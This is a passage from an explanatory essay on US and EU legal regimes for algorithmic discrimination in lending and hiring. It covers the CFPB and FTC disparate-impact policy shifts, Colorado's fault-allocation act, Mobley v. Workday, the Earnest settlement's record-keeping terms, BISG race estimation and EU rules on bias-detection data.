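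The political arguments about the rule are blunter. *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, presented the rule as part of an effort to remove race-based policies from government. Brad Lipton, a former CFPB official, called the rule "an open invitation" to large companies to discriminate.

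### Why the FTC stopped too

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency that also enforces the credit act, announced in August 2026 that it would no longer pursue any disparate impact claims. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported that the decision brought the FTC into line with other federal agencies.

The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* argues that no statute authorises the agency to bring disparate-impact claims and, independently, that such claims do harm. The FTC argues that nearly every policy affects some groups more than others, so businesses can reliably protect themselves from being sued only by adjusting their decisions to produce the right racial proportions. In its view, that amounts to the government requiring racial discrimination.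 It also argues that the defence of business need gives little protection in practice, and that courts are experienced at detecting deliberate discrimination behind a neutral excuse.

The complaint about proportions is partly right, because a gap between X and Y doesn't show that the lender did anything wrong, and a regulator that treated every gap as an offence would push lenders towards quotas. But the old rule let a lender defend an input by showing a real business need, so it didn't treat every gap as an offence.

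Looking for a less discriminatory alternative may itself be a racial decision. If the lender switches to the formula that halves the gap, it still applies the same weights to everyone, and no individual gets points for race. But the lender chose that formula partly because of its effect on a racial group. The FTC quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's view that disparate impact laws push employers into making decisions because of race. Supporters of these laws can answer that dropping an unnecessary barrier is different from favouring the people it kept out.

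Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* calls disparate impact a key tool against policies that are neutral on their face but discriminatory in effect. The FTC took part in the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), which warned that opaque systems make it harder for developers, businesses and individuals to know whether a system is fair. If that is right, opacity will often make intent hard to prove, so a lack of proof does not show innocence.

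The FTC's statement doesn't bind courts or states. Massachusetts accused Earnest of breaking the federal credit act, and also called the use of the college default rate an unfair practice under its own consumer protection law. The second accusation doesn't depend on how the CFPB or the FTC interprets the credit act. Whether the refused applicant has a claim may now depend on which state they live in, even though applicants in every state get the same letter.

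### Colorado divides the blame

Colorado has made a similar change in a different way. Its 2024 act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The law that replaces it in January includes duties to notify people, review decisions and keep records, but not that duty of care. People can still sue under the state's existing discrimination laws, and complying with the new act is not a defence.

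Under the act, as adopted by the Colorado General Assembly, a court divides fault between a developer and a deployer according to how much each contributed to the violation. A developer is liable only if the system materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way the developer had intended, advertised, documented or agreed to.

Suppose a software company sells the loan model to lenders. A court finds that the model discriminated against the applicant, awards 10,000 dollars, and decides that the company was 70 per cent at fault for including the address input and the lender 30 per cent for ignoring complaints about it. The company would owe 7,000 dollars and the lender 3,000. If the company had sold the model only for choosing who receives advertisements, and the lender had used it to refuse loans, the company would owe nothing. If the lender had built the model for its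 own use, it would not count as a developer and would bear the fault alone.

The act doesn't create joint and several liability, a rule that lets a claimant collect the whole sum from either defendant. Unless existing law provides for it, the applicant could lose the 7,000 dollars if the software company went bankrupt.

Companies can't undo this division by contract. A large software company might otherwise make every lender promise to cover the software company's losses from discrimination claims. The act voids such a promise where it would protect a company from the results of its own acts or omissions. This rule doesn't apply to developers who supplied the required documents but whose customers used the system in an unintended way. Companies may still buy insurance.

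To divide fault, a court has to establish what each company knew and did. Developers must tell deployers the system's intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations, give them instructions for human review, and notify them of important updates. Developers and deployers must both keep relevant records for at least three years. These documents would show, for example, whether the software company had warned lenders about the system's limitations for recent immigrants.

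The word "known" weakens this disclosure duty because the act doesn't require anyone to test for differences between groups. A developer that has never looked for them has no known limitation of this kind to disclose. The old duty of care also covered foreseeable risks, and a developer could hardly have met it without looking for such differences.

### Mobley v. Workday

A federal case in California is testing whether people can hold a system's supplier responsible when another company made the decision. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got no offers. He sued Workday instead of the employers.

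In July 2024 the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims continue, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, as Labor and Employment Law Insights explains. In May 2025 it preliminarily allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. The court accepted that the use of Workday's recommendation system could count as one unified policy, even though Workday's customers are different companies filling different jobs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

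Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law protects only existing employees, not job applicants, from disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. The California court disagreed. In June 2026 it refused to remove the claims under California law, and in July it refused to let Workday appeal before the case was finished. Both rulings appear in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. As of July 2026 the court had not decided whether the software discriminates.

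Mobley got this far without an explanation of any of his rejections. He relied on a pattern and on Workday being the supplier each time. To win, he will need evidence about everyone the software screened, because a person can be rejected a hundred times without being discriminated against. An explanation of how the system ranks people could then help to trace a gap between age groups to Workday's design rather than to a setting that one employer chose.

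The legal theory matters beyond this case because it would allow suppliers to be held liable, as well as employers. Each employer sees results for only its own few hundred applicants, so a small bias might never show up in any one company's figures. The supplier can see the results for all of them.

### What outsiders must be able to inspect

The Earnest settlement contains a practical list of what an investigator needs. For every model, the company must keep records of the algorithm, training and test data, parameters, dates of use and fair lending test results. For every applicant, it must keep the inputs, the model's prediction, how the company used it, the decision, the price and, for any loan made, whether the person paid. The attorney general's office can ask for raw data on Massachusetts consumers.

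An investigator needs both the model and the applicants' records. They could use the model to see how the score changes when they vary an invented applicant's time at address, but they would need the records to learn actual approval rates. The records would let them measure the gap, though they would have trouble proving what caused it without the model. They would also need the dates, because a complaint from 2017 is about the model used that year, and the company may have retrained it several times since.

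The reliability of explanation software matters more in an investigation than in a letter, because the defendant will challenge the result. Sovrano and colleagues assessed explanation methods against the AI Act and rated LIME far below SHAP for stability. A lender could fairly object to a finding based on LIME if another run produced a different main reason. But even a high rating doesn't show that an investigator picked a sensible baseline, and no method in the assessment can show who approved the model.

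Investigators often have the most trouble finding out which group each applicant belongs to. Regulation B generally bars US lenders from asking personal loan applicants about their race, although mortgage lenders have to record it. When lenders haven't recorded race, investigators often estimate it from surnames and addresses, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

Suppose 40 per cent of people with an applicant's surname belong to group Y and 60 per cent to group X. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 1,000 members of Y and 1 in every 1,000 members of X. The method multiplies each group's two figures, which gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Y and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for X. The estimated probability that the applicant belongs to Y is 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 0.6), or 67 per cent. The calculation assumes that, within each group, people's surnames have no connection with where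 they live.

The FTC calls such methods "dodgy" and cites criticism that they make many errors about racial minorities. Errors matter, but they can also work in the lender's favour. Suppose the method puts 20 of every 100 people in each group into the wrong one, regardless of whether they got a loan. The approval rates would appear to be 56.4 per cent for X and 45.6 per cent for Y, instead of 60 and 42, and the ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.81. The four-fifths rule, a rough test, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning, so the errors would remove the warning.

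Errors can also exaggerate a gap. If the method misclassifies poorer members of X as members of Y because they live in the same neighbourhoods, low approval rates caused by poverty will look like a difference between the groups. Asking applicants directly would be more accurate, as long as the answers never reach the loan officer or the model.

EU law has moved towards letting companies use sensitive data to check for bias. The GDPR gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, religion and health, so a company that wanted to check its model for ethnic bias might have no legal basis for holding the data it needed. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment of July 2026 extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. Companies must first consider whether other data, such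 as synthetic records, would be sufficient, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

Collecting the data is permitted but not required, so a lender that would rather not know whether its model is biased can decline. The conditions also forbid sharing the data with other parties, so a refused applicant who suspects ethnic bias can't expect to get the records and repeat the test. The applicant will have to depend on a regulator or court to obtain the lender's results.
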